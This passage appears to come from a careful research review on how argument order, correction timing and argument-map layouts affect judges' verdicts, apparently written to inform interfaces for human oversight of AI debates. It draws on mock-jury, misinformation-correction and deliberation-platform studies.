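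The second study also shows how hard it is to move a rebuttal without changing it. In the defence-first layout, the original D3 would have given participants Hans's explanation of the repayment before they knew why the repayment mattered. Engel and colleagues rewrote D3 for all three layouts so that Hans brings up the loan himself and the defence argues that he had enough money to pay his debts. The new version makes sense in any position, partly because it responds less directly to the prosecution.

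In *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* (2016), 32 students read four arguments for and four against on each of two topics, compulsory voting and genetically engineered food. Each argument answered one on the other side, but the students read all of one side's arguments on one screen and the other side's on the next, and could not go back. Those with weaker vocabulary and reading comprehension moved towards the side they read last. Stronger readers formed the same attitudes in either order, perhaps because they could match up the arguments themselves. If so, an interleaved layout should help weaker readers most, but the experiment didn't test one, and 32 people is a small sample for comparing readers of different ability.

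Some evidence also suggests that breaking up a side's case has a drawback. In 1992, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who developed the story model of jury decisions, compared evidence arranged as a story with evidence arranged by issue. According to *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025), people who read the evidence as a story reached stronger and more confident conclusions in the direction most of the evidence supported. An interleaved layout groups material by issue, so it could lose this benefit. But the same research found that people move towards whichever story is easier to understand, and in a debate that could be the false one.

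A rebuttal can also make people doubt claims it doesn't address. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by David Lagnado and Nigel Harvey in which mock jurors learned that an item of evidence was unreliable. The jurors then also trusted an earlier item less if it supported the same conclusion, even if the two items were unrelated. The effect depended on how close together the evidence and the discrediting information appeared. Layout could therefore affect how much a good objection to one claim lowers a reader's trust in others, as well as whether the reader connects the objection to the right claim.

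### Asking for a judgement along the way

The provisional verdict in Engel and colleagues' experiments had little effect on the influence of order. In the prosecution-first block, 61% of participants leaned towards guilty halfway through, yet this group ended with the fewest guilty verdicts. Engel and colleagues conclude that people correct for the bias in what they have seen so far. Part of the shift is unsurprising, since anyone who has heard only the prosecution should expect to change their mind when the defence speaks. Participants who leaned towards guilty halfway through still gave final estimates 24 percentage points higher than those who didn't, after allowing for order, but they may simply have found the case more convincing from the start.

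Judging after every item seems to matter more. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a murder case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a mother whose convictions an English court overturned in 2003. Each side had four items of evidence, always presented in blocks. One group rated the probability of guilt after each item, and the other only after each block.

Among participants who judged item by item, the average final rating was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and verdicts shifted in the same direction. Order had no significant effect on ratings or verdicts among those who judged only after each block, so the one rating they gave between the two sides was apparently not enough to create the effect.

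In a follow-up, 95 new participants, two of whom failed attention checks, judged the first block item by item and the second as a whole. The average final rating was 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, not a significant difference. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency comes from judging the most recent evidence step by step. The result is not decisive, because the reported statistics are compatible with anything from a 4-point effect in the opposite direction to a 15-point recency effect. They also did not test the reverse, in which people judge the first block as a whole and the second item by item.

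Judging item by item also made people's ratings more consistent with their own estimates of the evidence. Participants estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not. When Qiao and Lagnado put those estimates into Bayes' rule, the results were close to the ratings people gave after each item, but further from the ratings they gave after whole blocks. People who read the defence's block last, for example, gave an average rating of 50% when their own estimates implied 63%.

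People could follow Bayes' rule at each step and still reach different conclusions, possibly because order changed how strong the items seemed. The rule only combines the strengths that people report, so it can't correct strengths that already depend on order.

These results don't explain why Engel and colleagues found a recency effect even without a provisional verdict. Their case had more items, and participants couldn't look back, so the early evidence may have been harder to remember. In Qiao and Lagnado's study, people who judged by block saw each side's four items together. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for us to test this explanation by comparing them.

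### Court judges, prosecutors and attorneys

Most mock jurors are students or online volunteers. Wojciechowski and colleagues tested whether legal training protects people from order effects by recruiting 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. Each participant read summaries of the same six real cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Every summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and their order varied. In half of the cases, participants also gave an interim rating after the first part.

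Ratings were higher when the incriminating part came last. With ratings rescaled to 0–1, the gap between the two orders was 0.21 for laypeople, 0.14 for court judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. The differences between the groups weren't significant (p = 0.07), but with only 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of training. It does show that the order affects professionals as a whole.

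The interim rating roughly doubled the effect. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, list the average final ratings on the original scale:

| Interim rating | Incriminating part last | Exonerating part last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 5.38 | 4.54 | 0.84 |
| Yes | 5.77 | 4.00 | 1.77 |

People who had just rated one side's material reacted more strongly to the other side's. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the evaluation bias. An anchoring effect would instead have kept the final rating closer to the interim one.

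The largest order effect came from a drugs case whose two parts closely resemble a claim and its rebuttal. The suspect confesses to possessing amphetamine in one part, and a laboratory finds that the substance was salt and caffeine in the other. The laboratory result should settle the matter in either order. Wojciechowski and colleagues suggest that the effect was large because the two parts contradict each other so sharply. Reversing them also puts the rebuttal before the claim, which may make the rebuttal easier to overlook. The smallest effect came from a case in which the two parts disagreed only about whether the suspect had an accomplice.

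Participants filled in their booklets at home, so nobody could check that they read the parts in the right order. Wojciechowski and colleagues repeated the experiment in a classroom with 52 psychology students and again found both the order effect and the evaluation bias. When the students returned three weeks later to judge the same cases with one condition changed, only the order effect remained. Many remembered the cases, which makes flip rates hard to measure in people, because someone who remembers a dispute can't judge it afresh.

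Each side had only one part in these cases, so the study can't say whether interleaving would have helped the professionals.

### What this means for running scores

Someone designing an interface for overseeing AI might ask the judge for a running score, perhaps to see which argument changed their mind or to end a debate early. The mock trials suggest that this could give later evidence more weight. A score after every item was associated with a 19-point recency effect in Qiao and Lagnado's study, and a single interim rating doubled the effect in the Polish study. Bessis and colleagues describe a similar result in earlier experiments with made-up advertisements, in which people judged the second of two contrasting items more extremely if they had also rated the first.

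Interim judgements can also have the opposite effect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* mentions an experiment in which student jurors' tentative verdicts affected their final ones. Wojciechowski and colleagues summarise a 2016 study by James Yearsley and Emmanuel Pothos, which found that the more often people judged a suspect's guilt along the way, the less likely they were to abandon their initial belief. A running score might therefore exaggerate the effect of the latest argument or entrench an early opinion, and no study here offers a reliable way to predict which.

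The safest default is to ask for one verdict at the end. Researchers who need running scores could have a comparison group give only a final verdict. If an interim score is unavoidable, it probably makes sense to ask for it after a complete thread of claim, objection and reply, so that the judge has heard both sides of the point before giving a number. None of these experiments tested that timing. In the Polish cases, all the interim ratings that increased order effects came after only one side's material.

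### Why the older studies disagree

Psychologists have argued about primacy and recency for a century. *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* traces the dispute to Lund, who proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion" in 1924 after finding that the side people read first had more influence on their attitudes. In 1950 Cromwell found that the side presented second had more influence when both sides' arguments were strong, and that order had no effect when both were weak. By 1957 a review had concluded that Lund's law doesn't always hold, and noted that the studies differed in their topics, their rating scales and when they asked for people's opinions.

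Courtroom experiments are just as mixed, partly because they ask for verdicts at different times. In a 1998 study by Kerstholt and Jackson, which Engel and colleagues review, people who judged guilt after each item always showed recency. People who judged once at the end showed it only if they had received background information. But timing can't explain all of the disagreement, because in 1969 Stone asked mock jurors for a tentative verdict after each side's case and found clear primacy.

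Some findings seem to contradict each other only because the studies changed the order of different things. Wells and colleagues found in 1985 that the defence won more acquittals by making its opening statement early. Jurors can use an opening statement to interpret evidence they have yet to hear, so giving one early can help even if the evidence itself has more influence late. D. C. Pennington's 1982 study, often cited as evidence of primacy, put the strongest witness statements first, so it tested the order of strong and weak material as well as the order of the two sides.

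People also differ in whether the earlier or the later side persuades them more. In 1990 Kassin and colleagues showed people an ambiguous video of a confession, with one side's interpretation before it and the other's after. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, tended to accept the earlier interpretation, and the rest tended to accept the later one. The 2016 study of verbal ability tested for the same pattern in its readers and didn't find it. If a study includes both kinds of people, its average result depends on the mix.

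The choice of measure also matters, because a study that records only verdicts can miss a shift in belief that probability ratings would pick up. A verdict changes only when the shift moves someone across their threshold for conviction. In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 407 law students incriminating and exonerating evidence in different orders. According to Qiao and Lagnado's summary, the students rated guilt as more likely when the incriminating evidence came last, but they didn't convict more often. Engel and colleagues' first study had the same pattern.

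Finally, some apparent order effects may occur because only one side rebuts the other. In 1962, Insko varied whether each side's statement to mock jurors covered only its own case or also discussed and dismissed the other side's evidence. Engel and colleagues report that he found recency when only the second statement addressed the opposing evidence, and primacy when only the first did and jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute.

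## Corrections placed before, beside or after a false claim

The mock trials contained too few rebuttals to show whether a rebuttal works better beside its claim. Misinformation experiments use a smaller unit, a single claim and its correction. The experimenters know which claims are false, so they can measure accuracy directly.

### Fact-checks before, during and after a headline

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 36 headlines from social media, half of them true. Some participants saw a "true" or "false" tag immediately before each headline, some saw it beside the headline, and some saw it immediately after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

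Tags shown after the headline cut misclassification a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown beside it. Tags shown before the headline raised misclassification by 6.6% in one experiment and lowered it by 5.7% in the other. For false headlines alone, the difference between "after" and "beside" was not significant (p = 0.15). The advantage was clearer for true headlines, which people believed more a week later if the confirmation had come after the headline.

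Brashier and colleagues think the late tag worked as feedback. Readers guessed and then learned whether they were right, and a surprising answer is easier to remember. The results fit better with the idea that people store both the claim and the correction, and that the correction fades, than with the idea that false beliefs last because people refuse to revise them. If refusal were the reason, a warning given first should have worked best, since readers would have had nothing to revise.

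However, the groups differed in more than the position of the tag, because only the "after" group had to judge each headline before learning the answer. Committing to a judgement may matter, as it did in the Polish court cases. Brashier and colleagues expect tags after the headline to have a smaller advantage over tags beside it among people who scroll past without judging.

A similar experiment had a different result. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) showed people twelve true headlines and three invented ones, with warnings only on the invented ones. They expected warnings to stay effective longest when shown before the headline, because of research on the sleeper effect, in which a discredited message regains its influence as people forget why they rejected it. A meta-analysis of many studies had found no such recovery when the warning came before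 the message.

Two weeks later, belief in the false political headlines did not differ significantly between people warned before reading them and people warned afterwards. People who had seen the warning beside the headline believed them slightly more. By the end, the 418 people who completed both sessions believed an average of 1.36 of the three false headlines, and this number did not differ significantly between the groups.

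Grady and colleagues had less chance of detecting a small difference than Brashier and colleagues because they showed each person only three false headlines, rather than eighteen. The two studies' results differ on early warnings, but the label beside the headline did not work best in either.

### Myth first or fact first

A fact-checker who writes more than a tag has to decide whether to open with the myth or the truth. If the myth comes first, readers have it in mind when they reach the correction, and they read the correction last. If the fact comes first, it can shape how readers understand the myth. Some researchers have advised leaving the myth out, because familiar statements seem truer.

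Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, tested these options in four experiments:

| Participants | Corrections and time of test | Myth-first against fact-first |
|---|---|---|
| 588 US adults | Long texts on climate change, tested at once | No difference in general beliefs; fact-first better on one question |
| 1,002 students on an online course | Four climate lectures with their parts in either order, tested in the last week of the study | No difference |
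| 99 online workers | Short texts on topics such as alcohol and the brain, tested at once | No significant difference |
| 197 university students | The same short texts, tested after one or three weeks | Myth-first better |

The question that favoured fact-first asked what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which the correction gave as 97%. People who read the fact first answered 89% on average, and those who read the myth first answered 77%. Swire-Thompson and colleagues give this result little weight because it came from a single question. The online students already scored 4.31 out of 5 before the lectures, which left little room for either format to raise their scores.

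The delayed advantage of putting the myth first was small, and the order mattered far less than whether people got a correction at all. On a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, the largest difference between formats in that experiment was 0.02. The effect size was 0.28 when the comparison included uncorrected myths.

The two short formats also differed in wording. In the myth-first version, readers saw "Alcohol promotes sleep", then the same sentence marked as a myth, then the explanation. The fact-first version gave the explanation and then mentioned the myth once. The myth-first version's advantage could therefore come from reading the claim twice, from having it in mind during the explanation, or from reading the explanation last. Swire-Thompson and colleagues leave open which of the last two matters more.

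In the fourth experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people who had read only corrected myths about a topic later rated true statements about it as less believable than people who had read nothing did. The researchers caution that their test may have encouraged this by asking about closely related statements together. A judge who sees a page of successful objections might likewise start to distrust sound claims nearby.

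### The truth sandwich

The "truth sandwich" puts the myth between two passages of fact. Handbooks on misinformation recommend it on the theory that people remember the beginning and end of a text best. König (2023), in *Debunking nutrition myths*, found that such texts reduced belief in myths about vitamin C, carbohydrates and spinach. The study compared them only with texts that didn't address the myth in question, so it doesn't show whether the order of fact and myth contributed to the effect.

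*The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp, 2025) reports two experiments on cancer myths, with 1,046 people in total. The experiments compared the truth sandwich with a text that opens with the myth and then gives the facts. Both versions, available in the *Supplementary Materials for Truth Sandwich*, use the same three paragraphs with the first two swapped, so the experiments come closer than most to changing only the order.

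Both versions reduced belief substantially, and the sandwich had no advantage immediately or after two weeks. The researchers also looked separately at people drawn to alternative medicine, who are especially likely to believe cancer myths. In the first experiment, this group's ratings after the correction were 14 times more likely if the sandwich had no advantage than if it had one.

Kotz, Giese and König (2023), in *How to debunk misinformation*, had already found that order made no difference to belief in the myth. They gave 4,906 people in Germany texts of about 200 words on COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food, and again varied only the order of the paragraphs. The sample was large enough to detect a small effect.

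The sandwich did worse in a Dutch experiment with 752 people, reported in *Beyond Belief Correction* (Tulin, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025). It didn't reduce belief in the myth that the order in which people eat their food affects their weight, while one of four conventional fact-checks lowered the myth's credibility by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. The texts also differed in wording and in how clearly they gave a verdict, so the layout may not explain the result. Readers rated the intentions of the sandwich's writers at 4.95 out of 7, higher than the 4.61 they gave the writers of the more effective fact-check. Asking judges which layout they find fairer may therefore be a poor way to find out which one corrects their mistakes.

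In the cancer texts, the words "this is false" follow the myth in the same paragraph, so swapping the paragraphs changes what comes before the myth but never separates the myth from those words. These null results are good evidence that the order of a short correction matters little, but we can learn almost nothing from them about a rebuttal that comes two pages after its claim.

### Refutations in persuasive messages

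Research on persuasion, which deals with longer arguments, compares one-sided messages, which give only the case for their conclusion, with two-sided messages, which also mention opposing arguments and may refute them. A 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe covered 107 studies and 20,111 participants, according to the online summary *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more credible and persuasive than one-sided messages. Those that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive. An earlier study, *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages*, found the same pattern for persuasiveness.

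O'Keefe's main comparison is between messages with and without refutations. The abstract reports no result comparing refutations woven through the message with refutations placed before or after the supporting case, so it doesn't show that weaving them in works better. Sorting existing studies by placement would give a comparison that is hard to interpret, because the messages would also differ in topic, length and quality. To isolate placement, an experimenter would have to move the same refutations around within one message.

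Any effect of placement is also likely to be small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, including whether to make a message one-sided or two-sided, and found that the average differences in persuasiveness were small.

More importantly, these studies measure whether people move towards the message's conclusion, not whether their verdicts are accurate. A well-placed refutation can help a false conclusion as much as a true one. Suppose a technique wins over ten more judges in every hundred whichever answer a consultancy adviser defends. It adds ten correct verdicts per hundred when the adviser is right and removes ten when the adviser is wrong. If advisers are right half the time, average accuracy stays the same.

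### When the rebuttal may be wrong

In the fact-checking experiments, the corrections are always right, so a participant who believed every tag without thinking would get a perfect score. Someone overseeing an AI model cannot safely trust every critique, because a critique may be mistaken or deliberately misleading.

Suppose that a judge reads many claims, each with a rebuttal, and that a new layout raises the share of rebuttals the judge accepts from 60% to 80%. Suppose also that the judge can't tell good rebuttals from bad ones, so the increase is the same for both. The effect on accuracy then depends on how often the rebuttals are right:

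| Rebuttals that are right | Accuracy when the judge accepts 60% | Accuracy when the judge accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 54% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |

The top row corresponds to the fact-checking experiments. The bottom row could arise if a critic objected to every claim made by a model that is right 90% of the time. In that case, the layout that performed best in the experiments would do the most harm.

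False information can also benefit from coming last. In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, a 2023 experiment, people became better at judging statements about COVID-19 after reading correct information. Their accuracy then fell on the statements about which they later read misinformation. So part of the advantage of late corrections in some studies may apply to any information that comes late.

An overseer needs a layout that makes good rebuttals more convincing without doing the same for bad ones. Fact-checking experiments can't show which layouts do this, because they include no bad rebuttals. Much of their evidence that the timing of a correction matters also comes from tests a week or more later, when people had to remember the correction. Those tests are a poor match for oversight, where the judge usually decides with the text still on the screen.

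### Timing, adjacency and repeating the claim

Whether a placement would help an overseer depends on why it works. If a late rebuttal works because it is fresh in memory or comes as a surprise, a wrong rebuttal placed late should benefit too. If a rebuttal beside its claim works because the reader can compare the two, the reader may also notice when the rebuttal misses the point. In the library dispute, if the objection about the middle rows comes directly after the claim that the shelves will stand against the walls, a judge can see that the two conflict. An objection about the colour of the shelves would look irrelevant in the same place.

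In these studies, the evidence that timing matters is slightly stronger than the evidence that adjacency matters, although the effects are inconsistent. In Brashier and colleagues' experiments, a tag on the next screen worked better than one beside the headline. They suggest that a longer delay might help, because delayed feedback sometimes teaches people more than immediate feedback. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Emily Vraga and others, who showed people a climate myth and a humorous correction in a series of Instagram posts. People held fewer misconceptions when the correction came after the myth.

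Other work suggests that corrections work better when readers have the false claim in mind while reading them. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) compared ways of correcting headlines in two experiments. It found the most lasting drop in false beliefs when the correction showed the false headline together with the true one, largely because readers later recognised that they had seen a correction. An eye-tracking study, *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, also found that reminding people of the false claim during the correction helped them revise their beliefs.

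A reminder changes the words as well as the layout, so these results don't show that moving an existing rebuttal would help. But they suggest that repeating each claim in its rebuttal could be an easy alternative to rearranging a debate. In the block version of the library dispute, the reader wouldn't have to work out which rating was meant if "That rating dates from before builders cut a stairwell through the floor" became "The rating of 700 kg per square metre dates from before builders cut a stairwell through the floor".

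However, a dishonest debater could misquote the claim, and a judge who had forgotten the original wording might not notice. Putting the original beside the rebuttal makes a misquotation easier to catch. This advantage should matter most in long disputes, but the fact-checking experiments did not test this, because they showed readers each correction either with its claim or at most one screen away.

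## Argument maps in classrooms and on deliberation platforms

Argument maps are meant for long disputes, where an objection may appear pages after the claim it responds to. Logic teachers have drawn them since the nineteenth century, and some discussion websites now use them instead of comment threads. Researchers have mostly measured what people remember from a map, how well they reason after a course in argument mapping, or how they behave while building a map together. Far fewer have checked whether people who read a mapped argument reach the right verdict.

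### Reading a map instead of prose

The maps in classroom studies usually consist of boxes joined by arrows. Each box contains one statement, and its colour shows whether the statement is a reason, an objection or a rebuttal. A word on the arrow, such as "because" or "but", shows how the statement relates to the one above it.

In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) gave 400 students ten minutes to study either a map or a prose version of an argument about whether computers can think. The students who studied the map remembered more of the argument but scored no higher on a comprehension test.

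The same researchers ran three more experiments for *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (2013). Their recall test printed a statement from the argument, followed by "because" or "but", and asked students to fill in the reason or objection that went with it. Students therefore had to remember which statements belonged together. In the first experiment, 131 students studied for ten minutes. In the second, 286 students studied for fifteen minutes, and 199 of them returned a week later for another test. Average scores were low in both formats:

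| Argument and test | Maximum score | Prose | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 statements, studied in a lecture hall | 28 | 5.80 | 7.97 |
| 30 statements, studied alone in a booth | 28 | 4.29 | 6.18 |
| 30 statements, second experiment, tested at once | 24 | 7.76 | 10.83 |
| 50 statements, second experiment, tested at once | 24 | 5.26 | 6.47 |
| 30 statements, tested a week later | 24 | 6.28 | 7.58 |
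| 50 statements, tested a week later | 24 | 3.94 | 4.05 |

The map's advantage was statistically significant in both experiments immediately after studying. Format accounted for 8% to 9% of the variation in scores that remained after allowing for the other factors. A week later, the advantage was no longer significant.

In the first experiment's comprehension test, students judged whether each of twelve statements supported or opposed the conclusion that computers can think. Guessing would have earned six points. Prose readers averaged a little over seven and map readers about six and a half, but the difference was not significant.

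A map with colour-coded objections didn't help with this task, perhaps because it shows how each statement relates to the one directly above it, while students had to relate statements to the conclusion at the top. In the library dispute, the reply about the engineer's test supports the answer because it attacks an objection, but readers have to work that out by following the links upwards. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that students may have memorised the material without thinking it through, or may have needed more practice with maps than one introductory lecture.

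The second experiment by Dwyer and colleagues gave no sign that maps help more with longer arguments. The map's immediate advantage was about three points with 30 statements and one point with 50. These advantages did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that maps help less with longer arguments either. The result is still awkward for the memory account of layout, under which visible links should help more as a dispute grows, as Dwyer and colleagues had also expected.

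Their third experiment compared maps with outlines, which are indented lists like the library map in the first section. All 136 students read the same text about the right to bear arms. One group then filled in twelve empty boxes on a map, another filled in twelve empty lines in an outline, and the third took notes on a blank page. Average recall was 9.42 out of 24 for maps, 7.76 for outlines and 4.84 for notes. The map and outline groups both recalled more than the notes group, but the difference between maps and outlines was not significant.

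The note-takers were at a disadvantage because the other two groups received eighteen of the thirty statements already arranged. The comparison of maps with outlines is fairer, and it suggests that most of the benefit comes from grouping statements under the ones they bear on. If so, a designer could get much of that benefit from indented text, without boxes or arrows.

In all these experiments, students handed back the material before the test, so the gain in recall may help a judge less if they can reread the text. It could still help when a transcript is too long to keep rereading.

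### Courses that teach people to make maps

A course in drawing argument maps may improve students' reasoning even when they have no map in front of them. That is a different benefit from judging a particular dispute better because someone else has mapped it.

The most detailed example is a twelve-week seminar at Princeton University, which Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) describe in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*. Students mapped arguments from philosophy papers in small groups, spent about five and a half hours a week on further exercises, and revised their maps after feedback from instructors.

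Their notation shows whether a conclusion needs all its supporting claims or would hold with only one, which determines how much a successful objection weakens the conclusion. The indented map of the library dispute left this out. In their notation, claims that work only together share a bracket, while independent reasons each get their own.

Students took the logical reasoning part of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, before and after the course. The 105 seminar students improved by 2.6 questions on average, and 56 other Princeton students improved by 0.5. The effect size was d = 0.71, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The seminar students had started slightly lower, which left them more room to improve. After adjusting for this, the seminar's effect was about 1.5 questions.

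Cullen and colleagues also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 essays from a philosophy lecture course. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay scored them for structure, accuracy and understanding. The seminar students did better overall (d = 0.87), but the size of the effect is uncertain because only 15 essays came from the seminar (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 1.48).

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the maps. Students weren't assigned to the seminar at random, although the researchers tried to recruit controls who had wanted a place but hadn't got one. More importantly, the control students had no equivalent training in analysing arguments without diagrams, so hours of close reading with expert feedback might have produced the same improvement. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe follow-up experiments in which one group would see diagrams and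 another matched verbal descriptions of the same structure. Such a comparison would also help in designing a judge's interface.

A 2026 meta-analysis by Michael Pin-Chuan Lin, Daniel Chang, Jeeho Ryoo and Vivien Lin combined 14 studies of argument visualisation tools in higher education. According to FDU (2026), the university where Ryoo teaches, the tools significantly improved critical thinking and academic writing, but this description doesn't specify how large the gains were. Multilingual students and those learning English as a foreign language benefited most. In the small study of argument order, weaker readers moved towards whichever side they read last. Both results suggest that layout has more effect on people who find the text hard.

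The meta-analysis also found larger gains when teachers used the tools in focused, guided lessons than when they spread them across a whole course. Students in the Princeton seminar did well using maps throughout, but they also received an unusual amount of guidance. The meta-analysis compared lesson formats across studies whose students and teachers also differed in other ways, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a teacher changed the schedule.

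An older meta-analysis, Wecker and Fischer (2014), covers a wider range of software for learning by arguing with other students, including programs that don't use maps. According to Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a German service that summarises education research, the meta-analysis covered 1,235 school and university students and found a small benefit for argumentation skills (d = 0.39) but none for knowledge of the subject.

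Lafuente and Alvarez (2016) had students analyse their own online debates using either text or a graphical tool called DebateGraph. The results depended on whether the students or the instructor did the assessing, so students' own impressions aren't a safe substitute for a test.

Training judges this way would also be expensive. It requires instructors who are good at making maps. In *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*, van Gelder (2015) calls the shortage of such people a key obstacle to wider use. The training might be practical for a small team of professional overseers, but hardly for thousands of online workers who each judge a few disputes.

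### One step of the argument per judge

In 2020 the research organisation Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which scored verdicts against known answers. The researchers wanted to know whether a group of people could judge an argument correctly if each person saw only a small piece of it. If so, people might one day check arguments too long or technical for any one of them.

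An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built the best case for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert added rebuttals, which had to be quotations from the same review. The judges never saw the review itself. There were three versions of each argument:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim.
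- At depth 1, they saw the claim, quotations supporting it and quotations against it.
- At depth 2, the main claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations for and against. Each judgement covered either one subclaim and its quotations, or the main claim and its subclaims, which the judge had to assume were true.

At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted the main claim only if the combined judgements called every step likely to be valid, so one weak step was enough to reject it. For each depth, the researchers then chose the settings for combining judgements that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true:

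| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

As expected, judges with no evidence did little better than the 51% accuracy they would have achieved by rejecting every claim. With evidence, the method accepted very few false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones.

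These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. For the depth-2 trees, three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges' ratings of the same step varied widely, and most judges tended to believe whatever they read. The best depth-2 setting dealt with this by using a value close to the lowest rating for each step, which gave the most sceptical judge great influence.

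Ought's data don't show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1. Depth 2 took 1,552 judgements, compared with 344 for depth 1, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read. A fair test of the extra layer would give both versions the same number of judgements and the same amount of text.

The weakest-link rule helps explain why so many true claims failed. Suppose an argument has four sound steps and the judges approve a sound step 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will approve all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Larger trees lower this rate further unless the individual steps become easier to judge.

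Ought also examined the mistakes under a more typical setting, which let through nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked that crucial evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited about the politics. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history.

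A one-sentence rebuttal could have pointed out the step missing from this argument, but rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, which contained nothing about the missing step. In another case, an expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the words "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from details scattered across the review but hard to show in a 200-character extract.

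The true claims that judges rejected often rested on indirect evidence. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing strange scenes without calling a film avant-garde, and no short quotation would convey the overall effect. This resembles the story model's objection that dividing a case into separate points can destroy what makes it convincing. In eight of the twelve cases, however, the experts had also made mistakes in constructing the argument.

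Every rebuttal in this experiment appeared beside the step it attacked, so the judges could easily find it. They still accepted bad steps when critics couldn't explain the flaw. Critics therefore need to be able to write "this doesn't follow" and give a reason, whatever the layout. Ought proposed letting rebuttals be claims with their own evidence, but the experiment didn't test this. No one judged a whole tree, or the same material as prose, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tree format improved accuracy.

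### The Deliberatorium and ordinary forums

Online deliberation platforms instead use maps to organise contributions from hundreds of people. The best-studied example is the Deliberatorium, developed by Mark Klein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its maps begin with questions. Possible answers go under each question, and arguments for or against an answer go under that answer. An argument can have its own supporting and opposing arguments, so an objection and its reply are on the same branch.

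Authors must split a contribution into separate points and put each one where it belongs, and each point should appear only once. Someone who disagrees with a post is supposed to add a counterargument below it rather than edit the original. Users can also rate posts, so readers see other people's opinions along with the arguments. To test the layout alone, a researcher would have to hide those ratings.

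*Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* (2012), a preliminary report, describes the first large comparison of argument mapping with a forum. More than 400 members of Italy's Democratic Party debated reform of the electoral law, some on the Deliberatorium, an argument-mapping platform, and others on a conventional forum.

Published accounts differ on whether the forum or the argument map produced more activity. Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues report in *Supporting argumentation in online political debate* (2018) that the forum produced more activity and more ideas, and that its users thought they had collaborated better. Map users wrote fewer arguments that the researchers classed as self-referential, and they viewed and rated other people's posts more. Spada, Klein and colleagues, in *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation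 platforms*, found no significant difference in activity or in how many people stayed. A later case study by Klein, Spada and Paulson describes a similar rate of engagement, with more interactions and a more respectful tone on the map, although users found the map less intuitive. The accounts may differ partly in what they count as activity, such as whether they include rating posts or only writing them.

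None of these outcomes is a correct verdict. Electoral reform has no answer key, and a lively discussion can still reach a bad conclusion.

A second comparison, *The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025), measured rudeness. Two groups of more than 400 people, almost all in the UK, discussed eight newspaper articles. One group was randomly assigned to the Deliberatorium's argument map and the other to a threaded forum. Software scored each post for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average was 0.14 on the map and 0.19 in the forum, and posts scoring above 0.3 were about twice as common in the forum. Neither platform had moderators, so the difference can't be due to moderators removing rude posts from the map.

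Klein's explanation is that people in a busy forum compete for attention, and extreme posts are more likely to get noticed. A point's place on a map doesn't depend on when someone posts it, so people gain less from being outrageous. The software measures this only crudely. In Klein's example, it gave a sarcastic remark about someone's expertise a score of only 4 out of 100.

This experiment provides less evidence about adjacency than the word "map" suggests. The forum also indented replies under the posts they answered, so both groups could see what responded to what. But people using the map had to separate their points, label each one and avoid duplicates, and those rules changed what they wrote. To find out whether the arrangement changes a reader's judgement, a researcher would have to show new readers the same finished posts as a map and as a thread.

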